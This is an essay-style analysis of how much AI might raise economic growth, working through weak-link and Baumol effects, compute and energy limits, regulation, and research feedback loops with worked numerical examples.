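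Faster adoption would make Cowen's forecast harder to defend. A one-time gain of 15% adds half a percentage point to growth in the first year if adoption has a half-life of 20 years, one point if the half-life is 10 years, and almost two points if it is 5 years.

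## How tasks AI cannot do limit growth

Even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow, output would still depend on the work AI couldn't do. If AI draws up the plans for a house in a minute but the bricklayers and electricians take as long as ever, the buyers move in only a little sooner. Economists call such work a weak link. Nobody can skip it and it hasn't improved, so it limits total output. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do.

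### Why the fastest-improving sectors shrink

Weak links hold back growth partly through Baumol's cost disease, which is also one of Cowen's reasons for expecting only half a point. Total growth is an average of the growth in each part of the economy, weighted by that part's share of spending. With two parts, A and B:

total growth = share of A × growth of A + share of B × growth of B

If one part of the economy improves quickly, its products get cheaper. People buy more of them, but often not enough to make up for the lower price, so that part's share of spending falls. Total growth then drifts towards the growth rate of the slower part.

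The economist Benjamin Jones uses farming as an example. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But corn is now so cheap that this hardly matters for GDP, and farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to about 2%. A 10% rise in farm output would now add 0.2 percentage points to growth, compared with five when farming was half of the economy.

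How fast a sector's share of spending shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to something when it gets cheaper. At an elasticity of one half, if a product's relative price falls by 10%, people buy only about 5% more of it relative to everything else, so its share of spending falls. At an elasticity of one, its share stays the same.

Suppose AI produces a fifth of the economy's output and that fifth grows by 30% a year, while the rest grows by 2%. Total growth starts at 7.6%. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half, AI's share of spending falls to about 7% after five years and 2% after ten, and total growth falls to 3.9% and then 2.6%. After ten years the economy is 49% larger than at the start, compared with 22% if everything had grown by 2%. But total growth has fallen close to 2%, even though AI output still grows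 by 30% a year.

Something like this has already happened to computers, despite their gains in power. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. They take this as evidence that the elasticity is below one. It is good evidence about machines that get better at the jobs they already do, but AI might also take over new jobs, which would raise its share of income.

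### How much limitless AI would add

The standard way to put weak links into a growth model is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

Y = [s × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, X is the output of the tasks AI can do, and H is the output of all the other tasks. Each of them equals 1 today. The share of the economy that AI can do is *s*. At an elasticity of one half, the formula becomes much simpler:

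1/Y = s/X + (1 − s)/H

Suppose AI becomes limitlessly productive at its tasks, so that X goes to infinity and the first term disappears. If no workers move to the remaining tasks, H is still 1 and output rises to 1/(1 − s). If all the workers AI replaces move to those tasks, H rises to 1/(1 − s), and output rises to 1/(1 − s)². The second result assumes that these workers are as good at their new work as the people already doing it and have the equipment they need.

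The table gives the total gain, and how much it would add to yearly growth if it arrived evenly over 20 years.

| Share AI can do | Output if workers stay | Points added per year | Output if workers move | Points added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.56 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 12 | 100 | 26 |
| 99% | 100 | 26 | 10,000 | 58 |

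AI could be infinitely good at a tenth of the economy and still add only half a percentage point to annual growth, which is Cowen's figure. Karpathy guesses that remote work is 10% to 20% of the economy. If he is right, AI that did all of it would add between 0.5 and 2.3 points, depending on what happened to the workers.

The half-point result holds only if displaced workers do nothing else of value for 20 years, which seems unlikely. Many older workers would retire in that time, and young people would choose other careers. Some middle-aged accountants would never become good electricians, so the truth is probably between the two cases. But over two decades it should be closer to the case where workers move to other jobs.

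AI can also bring most of the possible gain without being anywhere near limitlessly productive. If it can do 20% of the economy's work and becomes ten times as productive there, output rises by 22%. The maximum gain is 25% if workers don't move to other tasks, so making AI a million times as productive would add only about three more percentage points. A forecaster can therefore be very impressed by AI's progress and still not raise her growth forecast.

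The limit vanishes as *s* approaches one. If workers stay where they are, raising the share of the economy AI can do from 50% to 60% lifts output from 2 to 2.5 times today's level, while raising it from 89% to 99% lifts output from 9 to 100 times. At 100%, no weak link remains and output grows as fast as AI's own production. In this model, whether AI can do 95% of work or all of it matters more than whether it can do 10% or 50%.

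### Where the 19% comes from

The best-known estimate of the gain from automating all cognitive labour is 19%, from Charles Jones's article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). Jones considers machines that can perform every task a human can, and thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate. But he expects weak links, the tasks AI cannot yet do, to delay the large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. For example, he writes, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

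His examples follow the same logic as the table. In a May talk with the same title, Jones (2026) pointed out that software is 2% of GDP, so infinite software would make the US only about 2% richer. The formula gives his figure of 19% for cognitive labour when AI can do half of the economy, workers stay where they are, and the elasticity is 0.2. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead, the formula would give 100%.

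Jones and Tonetti get almost the same result by a different method. They assume that cognitive labour earns a third of GDP, or half of all labour income, and use an elasticity of 0.3. The gain is then about 19% (they give 18%). It would be 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

The choice of elasticity therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers that estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These studies measure how easily capital replaces labour, including by handing new tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, so they use 0.3. That is reasonable, but all these estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work.

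The other big assumption is that nobody changes jobs. In Jones and Tonetti's example, the displaced cognitive workers are half of the labour force. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, they would double the labour in those jobs. Even if capital contributed no more than before, the gain would rise from 19% to about 48%. Over 20 years, that would add two percentage points a year to growth instead of 0.9. Cowen's half a point therefore looks too low for AI that can do all cognitive work, unless adoption is very slow or most of the people it displaces stop working.

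### Why past automation did not speed up growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones made weak links central to the economics of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and machines gradually take over more tasks. Growth can stay steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* human tasks each year. Workers then move into the fewer tasks left, so each of those tasks gets more labour and becomes a bit less of a weak link.

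Jones and Tonetti give a formula for this effect. If machines do a share β of all tasks, and workers are equally good at all of them, the productivity of labour is proportional to

(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in American business each year since 1950. At that rate, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, labour productivity rises by about 2.4% a year. Weak links could therefore explain why growth has stayed so close to 2%, which Cowen says he can't explain well. Aghion and his co-authors also showed that growth can become explosive if AI automates all of production and research.

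Jones and Tonetti then measured how much past growth came from automation. They had no record of which tasks machines did in 1950, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

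They then imagined that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The machines of 1950 did a limited set of tasks, and the economy would have spent less and less on those tasks however good the machines became. Capital, which earned 42% of business income in 2023, would have earned almost nothing.

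These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their 3.6-point lead over people would shrink to 0.1 points. The elasticity matters too, though less. With an elasticity of 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have reduced TFP growth by at least 57%. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

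They also use the model to simulate the future. In one case, AI continues the historical pattern of automation across the whole business sector. Growth in income per person rises to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. (Jones and Tonetti's January draft put the gain at 19%.) In the other case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, which shows that the model's assumptions have stopped making sense.

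The second case is far from business as usual, even though it still has weak links. But it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the US trend, so the US is not on this path yet.

Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation with different assumptions about whether machines can eventually do every task. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. But in the simulation based on the whole business sector, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so a forecast for 2050 based on that simulation doesn't depend on whether full AGI is possible.

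Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the timing. It puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, a more recent figure than the March draft's, and predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. It also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. This is only partly right. If machines can do every task, they can strengthen the weakest link wherever more machines would help, but a link they can't strengthen, such as a shortage of land, would still hold back output.

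### Weak links inside a single job

The same problem appears within a job. Cowen uses the O-ring model to argue that the weakest member limits a team, and *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to the tasks of one worker. In this model, the quality of the finished product is the quality of each task multiplied together, so a single bad step can ruin it. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others.

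Suppose a job has five tasks, the worker does each at 90% of perfect quality, and output is the product of the five qualities. Output is then 0.9⁵, or 59% of its maximum. If a machine does three of the tasks perfectly, output rises to 81%. If the worker uses the time saved to raise her two remaining tasks to 95%, output rises to 90%. The machine now does most of the job, but output has risen by only about half, and the remaining shortfall comes entirely from the two human tasks.

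In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating a task changes how well the worker does everything else, so one can't judge its value in isolation. Firms may have to automate several tasks together to make it worthwhile, so they might change nothing for years while AI steadily improves, then reorganise a job all at once. Workers' income can rise while machines take over part of their job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that indexes of how "exposed" each job is to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

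This makes ordinary growth more plausible while AI can do only part of most jobs. It also means that slow growth during those years is weak evidence of what will happen once AI can do whole jobs.

A whole software firm could run into the same limit. Suppose coding is a third of the work of releasing a program, and AI triples the amount of code the firm can write. With an elasticity of one half, the formula gives only 29% more releases, because people still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what breaks. The firm might not gain many users either, since people have limited time to try new programs.

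### Whether a remaining bottleneck means AGI has not arrived

Cunningham replies that an economy with human bottlenecks does not yet have AGI. He says that works predicting modest effects, including Jones and Tonetti's paper and Gans's work on O-rings, do so because in them AGI is still decades away. He asks why these researchers are so confident of that, if they are.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth stays low because machines take over the remaining human tasks slowly. The same formula implies much faster growth if that pace increases. By their estimate, people still do about 19% of tasks. If AI cut that to 1.9% in ten years, which would still fall short of full AGI, labour productivity would rise about 27-fold, or nearly 40% a year, assuming an elasticity of 0.3 and enough machines and other capital. So anyone who expects full AGI by 2035 can't cite their paper as a reason to expect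 ordinary growth in the 2040s.

But Cunningham's reply doesn't apply to knowledge-work AGI, which would leave all physical work as a weak link. Most of the short timelines are about this kind of AGI. Someone could expect AI to do all remote work by 2028 and growth to be 3% or 4% in the 2030s without being confused about what AGI means. In Jones and Tonetti's example, AI supplies unlimited output in a third of the economy, the workers move to other jobs, and growth is roughly that fast over 20 years.

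The reply also rests on the false assumption that every bottleneck is something a person does. In a drug trial, researchers have to wait to see whether the patients get better, and a new orchard takes years to bear fruit. Extra workers, human or artificial, wouldn't speed these up much. Full AGI would remove the bottlenecks in human work but leave these in place, so a remaining bottleneck doesn't always mean that AGI hasn't arrived.

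### When customers want a person

Another kind of weak link could survive even full AGI. If customers want a *human* teacher or priest, a machine that teaches just as well would not meet that demand. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) pointed out that chess has never been more popular, even though his phone can beat Magnus Carlsen. He also said he would rather watch Lionel Messi play football than a team of robots.

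Nursing and therapy are better examples than chess and football of human work that could limit growth. An hour of personal attention takes an hour of somebody's time, so the supply of these services can't grow much faster than the number of people willing to provide them. Chess and football need very few players to meet demand because millions of people can watch the same match.

Cunningham's answer, that the output of everything else would keep doubling, holds for the first several years despite Baumol's cost disease. Suppose human services are 10% of spending and their output never changes, while the output of everything else doubles each year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half, GDP grows by 82% in the first year, 22% in the fifth and less than 2% in the ninth. By then the economy is nearly ten times its original size and almost all spending goes to human services.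 The economy could grow considerably larger if displaced workers moved into those services.

A taste for human services could therefore end an explosion in growth, but on these numbers it couldn't prevent one. Growth would stay near 2% from the start only if the elasticity were very low and human services were already a large part of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.2, with half of all spending on human services and workers staying in their current jobs, unlimited machines would make the economy only 19% larger. This is the same calculation as in Jones's cognitive labour example, with human services in place of the work AI can't do.

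People might also spend a larger share of their income on human services as they get richer, even if the price stayed the same. Economists call such goods luxuries. If human services are a luxury, growth would slow sooner than in the example, because spending would shift towards them faster. Cunningham refers readers to an essay by the economist Philip Trammell on whether labour is a luxury in the long run.

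The long shift to factory clothes and recorded music, which Cunningham cites, shows that people will accept a machine-made substitute when it is much cheaper. It doesn't show what people will buy once cheap machine-made goods leave them with plenty of money to spare. Rich families buy factory-made clothes, but many also pay for nannies and private tutors.

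## Limits set by computing power, energy and law

Even if customers were happy to buy everything from machines, someone would have to build the machines, power them and get permission to use them. These requirements could still hold back output once AI can do every job and weak links in human work no longer explain slow growth.

### How many AI workers a chip can run

Cunningham's estimate of 100 million AI workers assumes that each H100-equivalent chip runs one. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one newer chip can count as several. His chip count looks too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled that year. At that pace, the stock would pass 100 million in 2027, three years earlier than he expects. But his assumption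 of one worker per chip could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* bases its estimate on tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models, and they produced perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day. A person's thoughts in an eight-hour day amount to about 240,000 tokens, so if a model's tokens were as valuable as a person's, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour of human work, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's final estimate is 7 million, or about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

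Two blogs give lower estimates. caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that an H100 takes half an hour to do an hour of expert labour. A chip can run all week while a person works about 40 hours, so one chip would replace about eight full-time experts. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the world's capacity at 6.8 million full-time AI workers. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, which would mean about two chips per worker.

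Epoch AI and caseymilkweed count only tasks that AI can already do, and an AI that could do every job might need much more computing time for the hard tasks. Comparisons with the brain imply far fewer AI workers. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Using Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the speed of a chip, one AI worker would need 6 to 600 chips. Today's models do useful work with much less computing power, so the brain may be a poor guide, but 100 chips per worker is a reasonable pessimistic guess for the first AGI.

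### Growth at 100 chips per worker

At 100 chips per worker, 100 million chips would run one million AI workers, less than 1% of the US labour force. The table shows how many percentage points AI would add to growth on Cunningham's other assumptions, with the number of AI workers doubling every year and other capital fixed. Year 1 is when the first AI workers start work.

| Chips per worker | AI workers in year 1 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | First year above 5 points |
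|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 37 | 24 | 34 | 43 | 50 | Year 1 |
| 10 | 10 million | 4.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 12.6 | 20.7 | Year 3 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 | Year 6 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Year 10 |

With 100 chips per worker, AI adds an average of 1.2 percentage points a year to growth over the first five years. Added to 2% growth, that gives 3.2%, close to the 3.3% that the surveyed economists expected by 2030 under rapid progress. So someone could expect full AGI and still forecast growth of about 3% for the next five years. But AI would add 5.8, 10.6 and 17.9 points in the following three years. Needing ten times as many chips per worker delays the acceleration by only a little over three years.

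An AI worker that needs 100 chips would also have trouble meeting the cost condition for full AGI. In July 2026 Amazon charged $55.04 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), so 100 chips would cost almost $700 an hour. Chips are cheaper on the spot market, where customers rent spare capacity at short notice. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's blog, implies a spot price of just under $2 an hour for an H100, or about $190 for 100, and few workers cost that much. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the $190 would fall to about $66 by 2030, which would be competitive with the hourly cost of a lawyer but not of a cleaner.

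### What an hour of AI work costs now

Current agents cost much less than $190 an hour on the work they can do. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a programmer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the programmer might earn $50 to $100. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost of a full workday at $7 to $30, using data on Claude Opus 4.7 doing financial analysis. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task and agents cost $0.94 to $2.39, though people may still have to check the agents' work.

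AI models cost more per hour of human work replaced when the tasks are harder. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated this cost for 2025 models from a METR chart in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human engineer. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time. Ord suspects that the prices for OpenAI's models were too high, and newer models can handle far longer tasks. Still, if costs keep rising steeply near the limit of what a model can do, the first AI that can do the hardest jobs may be too expensive to use for most of them.

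Some teams already spend more on AI than on people. One is the Nvidia team led by vice president Bryan Catanzaro, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees*. At OpenAI, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day in August 2026 at the prices customers pay, and each of the heaviest-using tenth was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher. These figures don't show that an agent costs more than a person for the same work, because one researcher may run many agents at once.

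AGI might raise the price of computing power. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* calculates that an H100 chip that could replace a software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price, because firms would bid for it until it cost as much as the engineer. AI workers could therefore be nearly as expensive as people because chips are scarce. Output would depend on the number of chips, not their rental price, and high rents would encourage companies to build more chips.

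### Restrepo's model

Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do any kind of work given enough computing power, whether or not that much computing power is available. In his paper, he works out what happens as computing power grows.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as growing food or producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, doesn't. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work in his model. If people alone did some of it, the economy would produce more and more of everything else alongside a fixed amount of that, and it would pay to move some computing power across. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

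Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is human labour measured by the computing power needed to replace it, and A is output per unit of computing power. As in Korinek and Suh's AGI case, a shortage of people no longer limits what machines can produce. Once Q is much larger than H, output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, far below what the surveyed economists expected.

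Under the formula, growth can also start slowly. Suppose computers can at first do 1% as much work as people, and computing power doubles every year. Output grows by 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 14% in the first five years, then by 24% and 39% in the next two.

Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so his model doesn't predict how fast the economy will grow. In the model, long-run growth stays near 2% only if computing power also grows at about 2%. That is hard to imagine while chips are improving. Even if spending on chips never rose again, a 30% yearly improvement in computing power per dollar would eventually make the stock of computing power grow by about 30% a year. Long-run growth near the trend therefore requires that chips stop improving or that some other scarce input, which the formula leaves out, limits growth.

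### Chips and electricity

Chip supply is already tight. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. According to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Google is paying SpaceX about twice the spot price for 110,000 chips.

The same post breaks the yearly tripling of computing power into three parts. Better chip technology contributes a factor of 1.4, new factories 1.2, and the shift of advanced production from phones and other devices to AI 1.8. That shift will have little room to continue after around the end of 2027, when AI will already be using 86% of one leading production process. New factories can't easily make up the difference, because the machines they need to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light will be in short supply until at least 2030.

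Without the shift from other devices, computing power would grow by about 68% a year. In the example with 100 chips per worker, AI's contribution to growth would pass five percentage points in year 8 instead of year 6. The post acknowledges that its argument resembles past predictions of scarcity that failed, such as Paul Ehrlich's losing bet that metals would become more expensive, but argues that chip supply responds less to high prices than mining does. That seems right for a few years, given how long factories take to build, but much less certain for a few decades.

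Not every chip will run AI workers. OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models for users in 2025 and the rest for research and training. Epoch AI notes that when a model works through long documents, its speed usually depends on how fast the chip can read from its memory, so extra processing power alone may not produce more AI workers.

Money could also become a limit. AI companies have increased their computing power partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer increase that share, quadrupling their computing power every year would require total spending on chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The world could afford that only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster, so the expansion would be hard to fund if AI added little to growth.

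Electricity looks like a weaker limit, though estimates vary widely. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 110 gigawatts, almost a quarter of average US electricity use. After four more doublings, to 1.6 billion, they would need nearly four times as much as the US uses. But OpenAI's figures also imply that power per unit of computing fell by about a quarter in 2025. If it kept falling at that pace, 1.6 billion H100-equivalents in 2034 would need only about 135 gigawatts.

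Another way to estimate energy demand is to start from the work AI would do. The central assumptions in the forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* imply about 20 kilowatt-hours per AI workday, or 2.5 per hour. At that rate, an AI workforce as large as the American one would use about a fifth of the country's present electricity. The estimate is fragile, because its author first assumed about 140 million tokens per workday and cut this to roughly 12 million after seeing better data. *Joules-to-GDP* gives a much lower figure, about 0.04 kilowatt-hours for an hour of computing and mathematical work.

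Doubling the workforce would raise output by about 59% before capital adjusted, and by the forum post's figures it would take only a fifth more electricity. Power generation technology is therefore unlikely to keep growth near its trend, but slow permitting for power plants and transmission lines might do so, at least for a while.

### Robots, land and minerals

Automating physical work requires robots as well as chips, and robot production would start at a low level. If factories made one million general-purpose robots in the first year and doubled production annually, they would take eight years to make as many robots as there are American workers.

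*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to Restrepo's model. If computers can't do even one of these tasks at any price, people remain necessary however much computing power the economy has. This is a serious limit on knowledge-work AGI, but not on full AGI, which by definition can do the physical tasks too. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects physical scientific research to advance less than digital research by 2030, though it also expects strong incentives to remove the bottlenecks.

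*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that no fixed input would hold back growth if the economy could reproduce all its inputs. AGI could make more robots, chips and power stations, but not more land, and the best mineral deposits would run out. Cunningham accepts that fixed inputs must eventually limit growth.

Fixed supplies of land and minerals would probably stop an explosion in growth only after several years, as would a preference for services provided by humans. Suppose land and minerals earn 5% of income and their supply never increases, while everything else doubles every year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half, output could never exceed 20 times its starting level, but growth would still be above 50% in the fourth year.

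### Sectors held back by rules

Law could more plausibly keep growth low from the start. The economist Eli Dourado argued in 2023 that AI might do little for productivity because rules, rather than a lack of technology, hold back some of the largest parts of the economy: housing, energy, transport and health care. An AI architect could design an apartment block overnight, but no one could legally build it where the zoning code allows only single-family houses. Cheaper engineering doesn't speed up permits for power lines, and health care has the slow drug approvals that Cowen mentions.

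Legal limits, unlike most reasons for expecting slow growth, apply even to full AGI. Suppose rules froze output in sectors that make up 40% of spending, while AI made everything else practically unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0.5, the economy would become 2.5 times as large, which over 20 years would add 4.7 percentage points a year to growth. If it were 0.2, the economy would become only 26% larger, adding about 1.1 points a year. So rules could keep growth fairly close to its trend if they were strict and people couldn't easily replace housing or medicine with other things. A complete freeze is a harsh assumption, though, because even with no new houses, AI could make existing ones cheaper to repair and insure.

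Legal responsibility could also keep people involved. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in reply to Restrepo, that the true bottleneck will be the cost of having people verify machines' work, and that people will be needed to take on liability. With full AGI, machines could verify the work at least as well as people. The bottleneck would then remain only where the law, an insurer or a wary customer required a person to sign off.

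Regulation might slow growth before anyone enforces it. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may be spending less on AI than the pair's model implies they should, partly because they expect restrictions or punitive taxes on their profits.

### Whether large gains would change the rules

Cunningham replies that rules would have to hold output further and further below its potential, and that the incentive to evade them or secede would become extremely strong. Keeping growth at 2.5% a year would mean forgoing about 96% of potential output after five years if potential output doubled every year, or about three-quarters after twenty years if it grew by 10% a year.

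Past cases only partly support this reply. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, although vaccines usually take much longer. Ride-hailing companies ignored taxi rules in many cities until the cities rewrote them. China let Shenzhen operate under more market-friendly rules from 1980, and its success encouraged the government to open other cities.

Many expensive rules have lasted for decades. Housing in San Francisco and New York sells for far more than it costs to build, yet both cities still restrict construction tightly. The US banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban outlasted Concorde. New York State banned fracking in 2014 and has kept the ban, though neighbouring Pennsylvania is one of the country's largest gas producers. In these cases, the people who would gain from a change were often scattered or lived elsewhere,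 while those who benefited from the rule or feared changing it were local and organised.

Rules seem to give way most easily in an emergency, or when someone can start without permission and win over customers first. Much computer work fits the second case because a firm can run its AI workers in whichever country allows them, while housing and hospitals are much harder to move. Even inside a company, restrictions tend to shift computing power to other uses instead of leaving it idle. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

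Moving activity to a country with looser rules would also take time to affect large economies. A country with no restrictions that started at 1% of US output and grew by 30% a year would need about 19 years to catch up with a US growing at 2.5%. Rules could therefore keep one country's growth ordinary for a long time after AGI. Keeping world growth ordinary would be much harder, because nearly every country would have to restrict AGI, including those with the most to gain from allowing it.

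## Whether faster AI research speeds up the wider economy

AI could also raise growth by speeding up invention, an effect that most of the calculations so far leave out. If AI can do research, including research on AI itself, technology might improve much faster than it ever has. But AI research could speed up long before progress in other fields does, because improving an AI model takes mostly computers, while improving a drug or an engine also takes experiments, trials and factories.

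### How research becomes growth

Economists describe invention with an idea production function, which gives the number of new ideas an economy finds each year:

new ideas = ν × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, meaning researchers and their equipment. A is the stock of ideas already found, which economists usually measure by TFP, and ν is a constant. If λ is one, doubling research effort doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is less than one, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find more, and negative if the easy ones have already been found.

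Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, which falls as A rises if φ is below one. In the long run:

growth of A = λ × growth of R / (1 − φ)

Korinek and colleagues set λ to 1 and 1 − φ to 3.1, taking the second value from Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. With these values, research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year just to keep TFP growing by 1%. The table applies the same values to other cases, starting from TFP growth of 1%.

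| Research effort | TFP growth |
|---|---|
| Stays fixed | Halves in about 32 years |
| Grows by 3.1% a year | Stays at 1% |
| Doubles every year | Reaches 12% in the fifth year and approaches 25% |
| Rises by more than 3.1% for every 1% rise in A | Keeps rising without limit |

Runaway growth requires the feedback in the last row, where better technology produces enough extra research to more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement.

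Even if self-improvement is the stronger effect, the result may be less dramatic than the equation suggests. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI progress can accelerate forever without becoming infinite on any particular date. To become infinite by a given date, each round of the feedback loop would have to get shorter, with its length shrinking rapidly towards zero. If each generation of AI takes six months to build the next, there can be only twenty generations in ten years.

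### Why ideas getting harder to find doesn't rule out acceleration

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries. They found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

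This is strong evidence that φ is below one, so a fixed number of researchers would produce slower and slower growth. But it doesn't show how fast research effort can grow. When only people can do research, effort can't double every year for long, because the population grows slowly and most people have other jobs. The number of AI researchers could grow as fast as companies could build chips, and growth would then be far above its trend even if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom estimates.

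The same finding gives some support to Karpathy's view that AI will help keep growth at 2%. If past growth depended on an ever larger research workforce, growth should slow as that workforce stops expanding, and AI might only fill the gap.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the case for acceleration in a 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* For most of history, he argued, more people produced more ideas, which raised output, which in turn fed more people. This loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI systems to do research even if its population doesn't grow.

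Davidson's argument explains why electricity and computers might not have sped up growth while AI could. But it requires AI systems that can do all of the research. If they can only do the thinking, the feedback loop still depends on laboratories and test sites, which are harder to scale up than chips.

### Why AI software can improve while the economy doesn't

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the idea production function to AI. They treat algorithmic efficiency as the stock of ideas, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. On those figures, doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. Bloom estimates that in the economy as a whole, doubling research effort eventually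 raises TFP by only about 25%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but AI software seems to respond unusually well to research.

It also shows that progress in software can have little effect on growth. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of about 700, while American growth stayed near its trend. Benjamin Jones had made a similar point about the falling cost of calculation in his review of Davidson's report.

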